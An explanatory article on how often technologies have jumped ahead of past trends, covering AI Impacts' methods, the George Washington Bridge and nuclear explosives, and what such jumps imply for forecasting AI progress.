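# How often technologies have jumped ahead of their past trends, and what this says about AI

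## What counts as a jump in technology, and why the jumps are counted

A technological discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that puts a measure of technology far above its earlier trend. The power of explosives jumped in 1945. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had around 4,500 times its power. Chess programs, by contrast, improved steadily. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program's rating stayed so close to its trend that the point in 2008 when it was four years ahead of it stands out on the graph.

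Both histories come from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) covers the explosives, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the chess ratings. The group collects such cases for clues about artificial intelligence, where people disagree over whether progress will follow past trends or at some point jump ahead of them.

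### Jumps, changes of pace, fast growth and social shocks

People conflate at least four things when they talk about sudden progress. The first is a jump, which is a one-time rise in level, after which improvement may return to its old pace. The second is a lasting increase in the growth rate. The third is growth that is fast but smooth, with each year's gain in line with the years before. The fourth is a sudden change in society caused by a technology, which can happen whether or not the technology itself improved suddenly.

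Invented numbers help to distinguish a jump from a change of pace and from fast, smooth growth. The numbers here are the kilograms per hour that the best model of an imaginary seed-cleaning machine can handle.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 440 | 450 | 460 | 470 |
| Change in growth rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 215 | 300 | 385 | 470 |
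| Fast, smooth growth | 100 | 125 | 156 | 194 | 242 | 302 | 377 | 470 |

In the row with the jump, the machine gains 10 kilograms a year, then 310 in a single year, then 10 a year again. At the old pace it would have reached 440 in year 34, so the advance came thirty years early, and the machine keeps that lead over its old trend. In the row where the growth rate changes, the yearly gain rises from 10 to 85 and stays there. The first fast year puts the machine only seven and a half years ahead, which might look like a single good year, but the lead grows by another seven and a half years every year. The smoothly growing machine improves by about a quarter each year from the start, so anyone could have forecast the 470 after watching it for three or four years.

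All three machines go from 100 to 470 in seven years, so their average growth is identical. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) point out in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* that a long-run growth rate also doesn't show whether a real product improved through many small gains or one large gain of the same total size. To find a jump, a researcher needs the values for the years in between.

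Real histories are less tidy than the table. Jumps and changes of pace often occur together, but one can occur without the other. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the invention of the printing press. This was a large change of pace, but the data for those centuries are so rough that Grace saw no clear jump in the number of books.

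A sudden effect on society is different from a jump in technology because it depends on what people do with the technology. Smooth progress can produce a sudden effect. In a 1999 model by Loch and Huberman, summarised by M'Hamdi and Jeong, a product improves gradually while users put off the trouble of switching, and each user's benefit depends partly on what other people use. Little changes for a long time, and then many users switch at once. A jump in technology can also have little effect on society. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds.

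A serious objection to counting jumps is that a trend can look smooth on a graph even when its consequences are sudden. In the discussion under Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a survey of 50 technologies, one reader argued that almost anything turns out to be continuous with enough hindsight and archive work. The reader noted that coronavirus cases followed a smooth line on a graph, and that progress in large ships may have looked gradual to shipbuilders but hardly to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the survey did not smooth things over in this way, since he classed radar as a discontinuity even though it went through several steadily better versions during the Second World War. This answers the charge of hindsight, but the reader's broader point still holds, because a smooth trend is evidence that specialists who followed the right measure could have seen an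 advance coming, and much weaker evidence that anyone else did.

### Trends, records and base rates

An advance is early only if it arrives sooner than we would expect from a trend. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, like the seed machine that gained 10 kilograms annually. An exponential trend multiplies by the same factor every year, like savings at compound interest. On an ordinary graph, it curves upwards more and more steeply, but it becomes a straight line if the vertical axis goes 1, 10, 100, 1,000.

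Assuming the wrong shape for a past trend can make steady growth look like a jump. If a quantity doubles every year and someone compares each new value with the average yearly gain up to then, the value after twelve years will appear to be ten years ahead of schedule. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts guards against this by treating a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and by leaning towards exponential in doubtful cases. That is usually the cautious choice, since an advance looks smaller against a trend that was already curving upwards.

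Most of the evidence about jumps concerns record trends. A record trend is the series of best values reached so far on some metric, by any method, like the world record for running a mile. It never gets worse, and it stays flat between records. Very little of what exists is close to the record. M'Hamdi and Jeong compared about 1.74 million electronic-component listings with the best values available. For the typical capability in their detailed sample of 29, only 1.46% of listings came within a quarter of the best value.

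Records tend to move in steps, even when no one would call the step a revolution. In the same sample, when the frontier rose by roughly a quarter or more in a year, that first year supplied on average 79% of the gain over three years. This average covers only periods that began with such an advance, which pushes it up, but abrupt advances are still common. To count as a jump, a step also has to be large compared with the trend before it.

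The words "by any method" also matter because they allow a single record for crossing the Atlantic to include ships, aeroplanes and rockets. A technology that has improved for years without being able to make the crossing may far exceed the previous record the first time it succeeds.

Some first steps have no earlier trend to compare them with. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of a brand of scooter, whose number went from zero to one on the first day of production. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks as well as people can.) By the usual measure, that first scooter was infinitely many years of progress. Every new thing begins this way, so AI Impacts sets these cases aside and looks for jumps in measures that were already improving.

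A base rate is how often something happens within a defined group of comparable cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer who knows only that a new customer is nineteen can start from the share of nineteen-year-old drivers who had an accident last year, then adjust after learning more about the driver. The hope is to do the same for AI by starting from how often technologies in general have jumped and adjusting for whatever is special about AI.

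The measured rate of jumps depends on which technologies are counted. AI Impacts followed up technologies that somebody thought had jumped, so its sample contains more jumps than a representative one would. It wanted to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to arise, and it treats its totals as a loose upper bound on how common they are. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* instead takes its technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had no particular interest in jumps. This is closer to a fair sample, but the paper relies more heavily on one person's quick judgement of each case.

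How common jumps appear also depends on whether they are counted per trend or per year. In the AI Impacts collection, about a third of the trends contain at least one large and clear jump, while the average rate is about one per thousand years of trend. Both figures describe the same cases, so a reader who sees only one could be misled.

### Why the question arose in debates about AI

The idea that machine intelligence might arrive abruptly dates back to at least 1959. That year, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that no "mechanical brain" would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones.

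Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, explained why the possibility that AI will reach human level in a leap deserved study before most other questions about AI's future. If AI gets there by continuing processes already under way, people can learn a lot by measuring how fast systems improve, how far they have to go and how quickly automation replaces workers. If it gets there in a leap, those measurements are much less useful. The likelihood of a jump therefore affects which other evidence is worth gathering. AI Impacts similarly argues that the more likely a jump is, the more effort should go into warning and preparation, and the less into working out when present trends will reach human level.

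The other reason for counting jumps is that they could be dangerous. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Grace described the worry as going from a world much like the present one to a world where AI does things that nobody has prepared for. A jump could also give one company or government a decisive lead. When a technology improves gradually, the newest version is usually only slightly better than the one it replaces, which rivals also have. After a large jump, the leader's nearest rival may be decades behind at the old rate of progress. AI Impacts says that a decisive advantage for one party, or a single critical moment of deployment, would arguably require a large discontinuity of some kind.

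Current AI safety planning depends on how often technologies jump ahead of their past trends. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, and cites the AI Impacts work as part of its evidence. Under that assumption, a developer can test safeguards against each generation of models and strengthen them for the next, and doesn't have to defend against arbitrarily powerful systems from the start. The plan can handle some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general.

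The plan's assumption is about progress relative to inputs, not calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could rise sharply, and capabilities might then leap from one year to the next while staying on trend for the amount of work that went into them. AI Impacts similarly says that AI improving AI would not strictly be a jump, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also points out that very rapid progress can still follow a predictable path.

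AI Impacts opened its list of cases in January 2015. That August, Grace asked the public for help in *Introducing research bounties* (2015), and AI Impacts (2015) offered between $50 and $500 for each good example of abrupt progress. At the time it considered two of its examples good, nuclear weapons and a family of materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. An ideal entry would show more than twenty times the normal annual progress in under a year, on a metric that covered a broad class of things. *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015) reported that the project received money from Elon Musk through a programme in which the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, picked the recipients.

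The bounty, which closed in November 2016, helped bring in around ninety suggestions, as did questions on social media, personal contacts and searches for abrupt-looking graphs. The researchers had not finished with about fifty of these when they wrote up their methods. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar 2016) quotes Grace as saying that big jumps are "fairly rare" and should not be the default expectation. Nuclear weapons were then the only case she had found that went substantially beyond a century of progress. By 2020 the count of events with large, clear jumps had reached ten, and Grace wrote that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Part of the change came from better suggestions and part from more systematic methods, so a count like this depends a good deal on how hard people look.

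### The kinds of evidence

Record trends are one of several kinds of evidence about jumps, and each kind covers something different. A record trend follows the best value ever reached on a single metric, such as the longest bridge span. A survey of technologies checks a list of inventions for breaks in their histories, and can include inventions that nobody measured well. Long cost and performance series track prices or performance over many years in many fields, and are better for showing the usual pace of improvement and how much it varies. Industry studies follow firms and competing designs, so they can show how a break affects companies. One of them, published by Sood and Tellis in 2005, followed 14 technologies in four markets. As M'Hamdi and Jeong describe it, the study found that performance rose in steps, with long stretches of little improvement between them. Economic historians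 study output, productivity and the spread of inventions across whole countries, where even a famous machine can take decades to make a visible difference. For AI, the main measurements are the scores of successive systems on standard tests. These bear on the question most directly, but they cover few years, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that smooth improvement can look abrupt when there are only a few models spread over a huge range of computing power.

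## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many more years the old trend would have needed to reach the same level. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more a large one. Using years makes it possible to compare technologies measured in different units, such as a bridge in metres and a bomb in explosive energy. The arithmetic takes a minute, but deciding what the old trend was takes much longer and can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

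### From records to years

Measuring a jump starts with choosing a metric. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a 1790s machine that removed the seeds from cotton, might have improved the amount one worker could clean in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, the number of injuries or the price of cotton, and each has its own history. AI Impacts chose metrics it could find data for, and left out those where jumps would be easy to find but uninteresting, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap grocer.

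The researchers then listed the best value they were confident of at each date. If a source gave a range, they used the lower figure, and if an advance happened between two dates, they used the later one. Both choices make the jump at that point look smaller, but they can make the next jump look bigger because it starts from a lower value or follows a shorter gap.

Each record with at least two others before it can be tested against an earlier rate of progress. Suppose the last record, five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend had been gaining two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years at the old rate, but the trend should have delivered five years of progress by now anyway, so the jump is 95 years. For any linear trend:

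jump in years = (new value − last value) / yearly gain − years since the last record

For an exponential trend, the calculation uses natural logarithms (ln), which turn equal percentage gains into equal steps. The growth rate is ln(last value / first value) divided by the number of years between those two records, and:

jump in years = ln(new value / last value) / growth rate − years since the last record

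### The George Washington Bridge

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) illustrates the method with the George Washington Bridge. The metric is the longest span, where a span is the distance between two neighbouring supports. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* uses this metric rather than total length because extra money can add spans to a bridge more easily than it can lengthen each one.

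The record span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929. That is 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.77 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge opened with a span of 1,067 metres, which beat the record by 503 metres. At 3.77 metres a year, 503 metres would take 133.4 years. Two years had passed since the last record, so the jump is about 131 years. (AI Impacts works in feet and gets 132.)

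For an exponential trend, the growth rate is ln(564/176) / 103, or about 1.13% a year. The new bridge was 1.89 times as long as the old record, and ln(1.89) divided by that growth rate is about 56 years. Subtracting the two years between the bridges leaves 54 years. The choice of curve therefore changes the bridge's classification from "large" to "moderate".

One reason to prefer the straight line here is that AI Impacts treats a trend as linear if it doesn't curve upwards, and this one didn't. The record grew by about 5.7 metres a year from 1826 to 1849, but by only 3.2 metres a year from 1849 to 1929. However, AI Impacts concedes that the history of bridge spans isn't close to either shape, and the starting year also matters.

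| First year of the trend | Record span that year | Jump if linear | Jump if exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 176 m | 131 years | 54 years |
| 1849 | 308 m | 155 years | 82 years |
| 1869 | 384 m | 166 years | 98 years |

Starting the trend later makes the jump bigger under either curve, because it leaves out the fast early progress. The bridge is more than fifty years ahead of its trend in every version, which is fairly good evidence that the jump was large. But a figure like 132 years is more precise than the method justifies.

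Grace is unsure why the bridge was so long. The crossing was unusually valuable, and by 2016 the bridge was the busiest motor-vehicle bridge in the world. A new theory of bridge design also allowed it to be much thinner for its length than most long suspension bridges and to go without the usual trusses.

An exponential curve sometimes gives a larger jump than a straight line. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* applies the same approach to the record for travelling round the world. The first record by aeroplane, in 1931, was 11 years early on a straight line, which measures progress in days saved, and 40.5 years early on an exponential curve, which measures it in percentage reductions. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year early on the straight line and 27.5 years early on the exponential curve. Travel time can't fall below zero, but a straight line eventually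 predicts that it will, and just before that point almost any advance looks on schedule. Other curves can change the result even more. The *Great Eastern*'s lead shrinks from around 400 years to 11 or 13 if ship sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

### Rules for reading the old trend

AI Impacts calculates a trend's rate of progress from its first and last records instead of fitting a line through all of them. This is easy to check, but an unusual record at either end skews the result. AI Impacts estimates that the 1826 record, set by the Menai Suspension Bridge, was itself a 146-year jump.

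A single surprising advance doesn't change the pace that AI Impacts expects next. After two in a row, it recognises a faster trend starting at the third point. So the second of two quick advances can count as a jump even if people at the time had already raised their expectations. Whether a researcher finds any jumps sometimes depends on how readily they start a new trend. In land speed records, AI Impacts finds no jumps of more than ten years when it measures against a single trend line, but four of 12 to 25 years when it divides the same history into several lines.

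Catching up after a long stagnation doesn't count as a jump. If a record goes unbroken for a century and then one advance makes all the progress expected in that time, the advance is worth 100 years, and subtracting the 100 years that passed leaves zero. This is right for measuring how early an advance came, though people at the time would have seen a sudden change.

A jump of many years also isn't necessarily a clear break from the trend. The Chakzam Bridge of 1430 scores 2,230 years, far more than the George Washington Bridge, but the records before it are few and very old. One researcher, Grace, therefore judged whether each new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed "robust". Only 20 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more passed. Among the bridges, Grace thought only the George Washington Bridge clearly stood out. The bridge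 study also uses "robust" in a weaker sense, for five bridges that still counted as jumps when the researchers tried a few different straight lines for the past trend.

These are one person's opinions about graphs, and someone else would probably disagree with some of them. Grace expected that more work might change one or two of the ten events on the list of large, robust jumps, and would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

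### Describing the past and predicting it

Korzekwa distinguishes two questions that a jump might help answer, namely how progress happened and how well a forecaster would have done at the time. The answers sometimes differ, but usually the same calculation works for both, because there was a clear trend and the natural forecast was that it would continue.

One reason is that later data can show what the trend was. When aeroplanes first flew the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, steamships had been getting faster for decades, but it was unclear whether their progress was linear or exponential. Voyages after 1919 showed that it was linear. With that knowledge, Korzekwa puts the flight about 500 years ahead of steamships, while AI Impacts' published table gives 351 years. A forecaster in 1919 might reasonably have assumed exponential progress, and would then have been wrong by far fewer years.

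People in the past also had different information from what we have now. A modern list of record bridges or tall buildings draws on sources from all over the world, and perhaps nobody at the time knew of every entry. Secrecy made weapons even harder to track. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that no one knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear projects when the first nuclear weapon exploded in 1945.

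On the other hand, people sometimes knew of an advance years before it set a record. Othmar Ammann's design for the George Washington Bridge dates from 1924, according to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*. It had a planned span of about 3,500 feet, more than twice that of any earlier suspension bridge (the 564-metre record came five years later). A forecaster who had seen the design and believed it would be built could have predicted the 1931 record almost exactly, regardless of the trend.

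By the AI Impacts method, the second transatlantic telegraph cable, finished in 1866, was 1,335 years ahead of the past trend. That trend ran through a series of ships and the first cable, which carried messages in 1858 but worked very badly. The second cable was about as good as a typical high-performance cable of its day. For someone making a forecast between the two cables, asking how soon engineers could get a normal cable working, or when investors would pay for another attempt, would have been much more useful than extending the trend.

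AI Impacts concentrated on describing jumps. One of Korzekwa's reasons was that judging how surprising they were requires inventing a forecaster and guessing what that person would have believed, which is subjective and hard for others to check. Descriptions are also easier to compare across technologies, and researchers can later use them to build forecasting tests. This seems a sensible choice for counting jumps, but it means the number of years doesn't measure how surprised well-informed people were.

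Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested forecasts directly for 53 technologies. For many past dates, they forecast later costs using only costs from the few years before each date. They made every forecast with the same formula, so they didn't have to guess what anyone believed at the time, but the formula couldn't account for engineers' plans.

### Weaknesses of the unit and some alternatives

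The same improvement is worth more years in a slow trend than in a fast one. AI Impacts calculates that the record bridge span grew by about 0.25 feet a year before 1826 and 35 feet a year afterwards. The Chakzam Bridge's span of 137 metres was a jump of 2,230 years, while the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, which took the record in 1998 with a span of 1,991 metres, was a jump of 56 years.

For exponential trends, the difference becomes very large. The table shows how many times better than the last record a new record set a year later must be to count as a jump.

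| Earlier growth | Needed for a moderate jump (10 years) | Needed for a large jump (100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.01 times | 1.11 times |
| 1% a year | 1.12 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% a year | 2.9 times | about 15,000 times |
| Doubling every year | 2,048 times | about 2,500,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 times |

In a field that doubles every year, a large jump is close to impossible. A commenter in the discussion under *A prior for technological discontinuities* gave an example. When the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million, a secret project costing $1 trillion would have been a 10,000-fold leap. But AI computing was growing so fast that this would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little to count even as a moderate jump. So a fast-moving field may have had some very abrupt events even if it has had no jumps of ten years.

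Ratios avoid this problem because they compare the new record only with the last one. Doublings express the same ratio on a logarithmic scale, so an eightfold improvement is three doublings. Here is how the units compare for four advances that Grace judged to be large and clear.

| Advance | Years of earlier progress | Ratio to the last record | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington Bridge | 132 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
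| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 351 | about 4 | 2 |
| *Great Eastern* | about 400 | about 5 | 2.3 |
| Nuclear weapons | about 7,000 | about 2,250 | 11 |

The advances rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ. The jump for nuclear weapons is about 53 times as large as the bridge's in years, 12 times in doublings and nearly 1,200 times in ratios. Ratios and doublings have the advantage of not depending on anyone's choice of trend, but they can't show whether an advance was early, since a doubling is routine for computer chips and extraordinary for bridges. They also work only on a scale with a true zero. A chess rating of 2,800 isn't twice as good as one of 1,400 in any useful sense, but we can still ask how many years early a program reached 2,800.

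Neither years nor ratios reflect how noisy the trend was. One way to account for noise is to divide the surprise by the standard deviation of the yearly changes (roughly how far a typical year strays from the average), as Farmer and Lafond do with their forecast errors. In their data, costs in the American car industry and the cost of methanol both fell by about 8% a year, but the standard deviation was about 5 percentage points for cars and 14 for methanol. If either cost had fallen by a third in a single year, it would have been about four years ahead of its trend. The surprise would have been about 6.5 standard deviations for cars, which is far outside normal experience, and 2.3 for methanol, which is unusual but not unheard of.

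Measuring in years accounts for noise better than this example suggests, because Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to fluctuate more. By their fitted line, an ordinary lucky year, one standard deviation better than average, puts a technology about 0.8 years ahead if its cost falls by 40% a year, and about 1.8 years ahead if it falls by 2%. Measuring jumps in standard deviations would correct for this difference, but that requires regular observations, and many record trends consist of a few values scattered over centuries. For such trends, the label "robust" is a rough substitute, based on a researcher's judgment instead of statistics.

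Sempere also measures a lead by how long it lasted. The *Great Eastern* was launched in 1858, and no passenger ship exceeded its length until 1899, so it was 41 years ahead. This measure needs no assumption about the earlier trend, but it depends on what rivals did next, and nobody can calculate it until the record falls. The George Washington Bridge looks much less remarkable by this measure, because the Golden Gate Bridge overtook it in 1937, after six years. That suggests the earlier rate of progress was by then a poor guide to what bridge builders could do.

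## Nuclear weapons and the energy of explosives

People who argue that technology can jump ahead of past trends often point to nuclear weapons. The jump is clearest in the relative effectiveness factor, which is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of an explosive. TNT itself has a factor of 1.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by the energy they release per unit of weight, relative to TNT. This factor rose slowly from about 0.5 for gunpowder, around the year 800, to about 2 for hexanitrobenzene in 1942. It then reached about 4,500 with Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

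That number assumes an exponential trend. A rise from 0.5 to 2 in a thousand years is growth of ln(2/0.5) / 1,000, or about 0.14% a year. The 2,250-fold increase from 2 to 4,500 would then take ln(2,250) divided by that rate, or about 5,600 years. If the trend were linear instead, it would gain 1.5 every thousand years, and the additional 4,498 would take about three million years. These calculations are rough, and small changes to the inputs also affect the results.

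| Assumed trend before 1945 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years | about 5,600 years |
| Exponential, 0.5 to 1.8 between 800 and 1942 | about 7,000 years |
| Exponential, 20% a century | about 4,200 years |
| Linear, 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years | about 3 million years |

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives the 20% figure as the gain for conventional explosives in the hundred years before the bomb. The choice of curve matters even more here than for the George Washington Bridge, but it can't change the classification, because no plausible continuation of the old trend comes near 4,500.

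If anything, the comparison understates the bomb's jump, because AI Impacts used the weight of the whole weapon for Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive for everything earlier. Fat Man weighed 4,700 kilograms and contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium (Wellerstein 2013, *Kilotons per kilogram*). Most of the rest was the casing and the ordinary explosives that compressed the plutonium.

### Why there was no feeble first bomb

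Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms into new molecules, which involves the electromagnetic force. Nuclear weapons split the nuclei of atoms and draw on the much stronger force that holds nuclei together. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT contains 4.6 megajoules, and compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical source on the list, contains 142. Decaying tritium, the least energy-dense nuclear source, contains about 584,000, and uranium contains more than 80 million. Nothing on the list falls between hydrogen and tritium, so chemists could not have reached nuclear energy densities by finding slightly better chemicals.

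A technology with far more energy available than its predecessors won't necessarily cause a jump, since the first device might waste nearly all of that energy. Grace gives the example of jet-propelled cars. Jets were capable of far higher speeds than piston engines, but the first jet car to beat the piston-engined ones was only a little faster. She argued that the first nuclear weapons couldn't have been such a small improvement because they need a critical mass. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split other nuclei. With too little material, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out.

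In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from low-grade plutonium would blow itself apart early and release little energy, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, which yielded only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was also very light, so its energy per kilogram was closer to that of other nuclear weapons. Figures from the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, whom Wellerstein quotes, support the reply. The least efficient fission warheads yielded about 0.0005 kilotons per kilogram, which is still 500 times as much as TNT. A first bomb with that energy per kilogram would have been about 4,000 years ahead of the rounded trend. A 20-kiloton device would have had to weigh 10,000 tonnes to release no more energy per kilogram than the best chemical explosive.

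So the energy gap explains the size of the jump, and the critical mass at most explains why it came in one step. Even without a critical mass, the jump would have been very fast. Less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the first nuclear explosion (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). If weapons had improved steadily over that time, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

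Progress stayed fast after the war. By 1960 the best factor was about 5 million, more than a thousand times Fat Man's. That is a doubling every year and a half, compared with one every 500 years for chemical explosives. Much of the gain came from hydrogen bombs, which also fuse light nuclei. AI Impacts tested only Fat Man for a jump, so its count leaves out any jumps that hydrogen bombs may have caused.

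The improvement then ran into limits. Taylor wrote in 1987 that the best American weapon yielded about 6 kilotons per kilogram. He thought this was close to the practical maximum, because a weapon flies apart before all its fuel has reacted. The largest weapon ever detonated was the Soviet Union's 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, according to *The rise and fall of nuclear weapons testing* (2026). It weighed 27 tonnes, so it yielded less than 2 kilotons per kilogram. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Design of a modern thermonuclear weapon* gives a weight of about one kilogram per kiloton of yield for modern warheads, compared with 300 kilograms in 1945.

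### A late discovery and a rush to use it

Physics determined how much energy was available, but not when anyone would use it or how much they would spend. Physicists discovered fission only in 1938, and from about 1939 most came to think a bomb was plausible. Grace suspects that a bomb was already worth a huge effort by then. There was no long period in which governments knew about the possibility and made small, cheap attempts.

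The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. Grace puts this at roughly 1% of US output in 1943, spread over a few years. About 90% of the money went on building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. The project pursued several methods of enriching uranium at once, which accounted for around half its cost and suggests the government was paying heavily for speed. Other countries' later nuclear programmes were much cheaper.

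The large budget probably doesn't explain the jump, because a smaller one would likely have produced a similarly powerful bomb a few years later. But the rush may have eliminated some clumsy early versions. Korzekwa argues that the first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use, and considers the bomb the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project's scientists needed to make a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so they solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Without those constraints, he thinks, they would probably have built at least one test device that was useless as a weapon. Even so, their predictions of the first explosion's power varied widely, and some expected it to fail completely.

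Grace also considers the timing a coincidence. The discovery came just before the largest war in history, which made every military technology more valuable, and it's hard to see how either could have caused the other.

### What an explosion cost

Energy per kilogram matters if a plane has to carry the bomb. A government that just wants to blow things up cheaply would care more about energy per dollar, and there is no evidence of a jump in that measure. These are AI Impacts' estimates in 2014 dollars.

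| Explosive | Cost for the energy of one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early atomic bombs, production only | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, including development | $111,000 |

On these figures, an atomic explosion cost more than a chemical one, even excluding development costs. However, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) gives nearly equal costs of $25 million for a bomb and $21 million for the equivalent TNT.

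The cost data are very weak. The price of the bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission, just before take-off, whether he knew what it had cost. The TNT price is about 25 years older and leaves out the casing and everything else that turns an explosive into a bomb. AI Impacts has no long series of prices, so it can't measure a jump in cost. The estimates support little more than the claim that nuclear weapons weren't radically cheaper at first.

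This rough result bears on one theory of why progress is usually smooth. The theory assumes that every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, and that people carry out each one as soon as it is worth the price. New technologies could then be suddenly powerful, but they would never suddenly offer much more value for money. The bomb seems to fit, since it was both enormously powerful and enormously expensive, but Grace points out that nobody had considered the project earlier and rejected it as too expensive. Once governments took the idea seriously, they were willing to spend a noticeable share of national income on it.

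### Fire raids and atomic bombs

Energy is only a rough guide to destruction, and the bombing of Japan in 1945 allows a more direct comparison of nuclear and conventional attacks. On the night of 9 March, 279 American B-29 bombers dropped 1,500 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo in two and a half hours (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2007). Wellerstein (2014), in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, estimates that the raid killed between 80,000 and more than 100,000 people. Wilson, in *Rethinking Nuclear Weapons*, ranks attacks on 68 Japanese cities by deaths and places Hiroshima second, after Tokyo.

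But the March raid was unusually deadly. *Perdition*, a study of another large raid on Tokyo five weeks later, gives a death toll of 2,459. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reported in 1946 that a single raid destroyed 47% of Yokohama and killed fewer than 5,000 people.

| Attack | American planes | Square miles destroyed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 9–10 March | 279 | about 15 | 80,000 to over 100,000 |
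| Tokyo, 13–14 April | 327 | 11.4 | 2,459 |
| Hiroshima, 6 August | 3 or 4 | over 4 | 90,000 to 160,000 |
| Nagasaki, 9 August | 3 or 4 | about 2 | 39,000 to 80,000 |

The death tolls for Hiroshima and Nagasaki are Wellerstein's ranges. The Survey's total for the two cities was lower, about 100,000. E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic?* gives 130,000 to 230,000 deaths, roughly half of them in the months after the explosions.

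The attack on Hiroshima destroyed about 20 times as much area per plane as the March raid, or about 75 times as much if we count only the plane that carried the bomb. This is a large advance, but much smaller than the 2,250-fold gain in energy per kilogram. Part of the reason is that incendiary bombs start fires fueled by the city itself, so the energy in the bombs is a poor measure of the damage they do.

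The atomic bomb also killed a larger share of the people in the area attacked. By Wellerstein's figures, the March raid killed no more than 7% of the people in the targeted parts of Tokyo, while the atomic bomb killed 26% to 46% of the people in Hiroshima. He estimated that the same bomb on Tokyo would have destroyed about a third as much area as the fire raid but killed two to four times as many people. Surprise accounts for some of the difference in death rates. Hiroshima had received the all-clear because so few planes were approaching, and people hadn't taken shelter.

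In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano compared the cost per death of fire raids and atomic bombs. He assumed that fire raids cost around $10,000 per death, a figure he marked as uncertain, and that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. On those assumptions, the wartime bombs were about as cost-effective as fire raids, even including the full cost of the Manhattan Project, and by 1950 atomic bombs were ten times cheaper. But 100,000 deaths per bomb is near the top of the range of estimates. If the Survey's total is right, the wartime bombs cost twice as much per death as he calculated.

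### Whether the jump can be explained away

These comparisons give some support to the view that nuclear weapons developed more gradually. Christiano argues that they took about four years to make and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. On this view, the physics was known for years before 1945. The main bottleneck was producing uranium and plutonium, which required building up an industry. The United States had made only nine bombs by the end of its 1946 tests. Several commenters on Christiano's post argued that in 1948 it still had too few bombs, and its bombers were too slow, to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union.

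Critics reply that this account relies on hindsight, an objection that Sempere's survey also faced. If you can choose any metric and a short enough time window, even the explosion of a single bomb is continuous. An account that could fit any event does not help predict the next one. Few people in 1935 would have thought to track enriched uranium output, because nobody yet knew what the material was good for. Measurements of atomic masses, which could show how much energy splitting a nucleus would release, were a better clue to the bomb's power than any trend in explosives.

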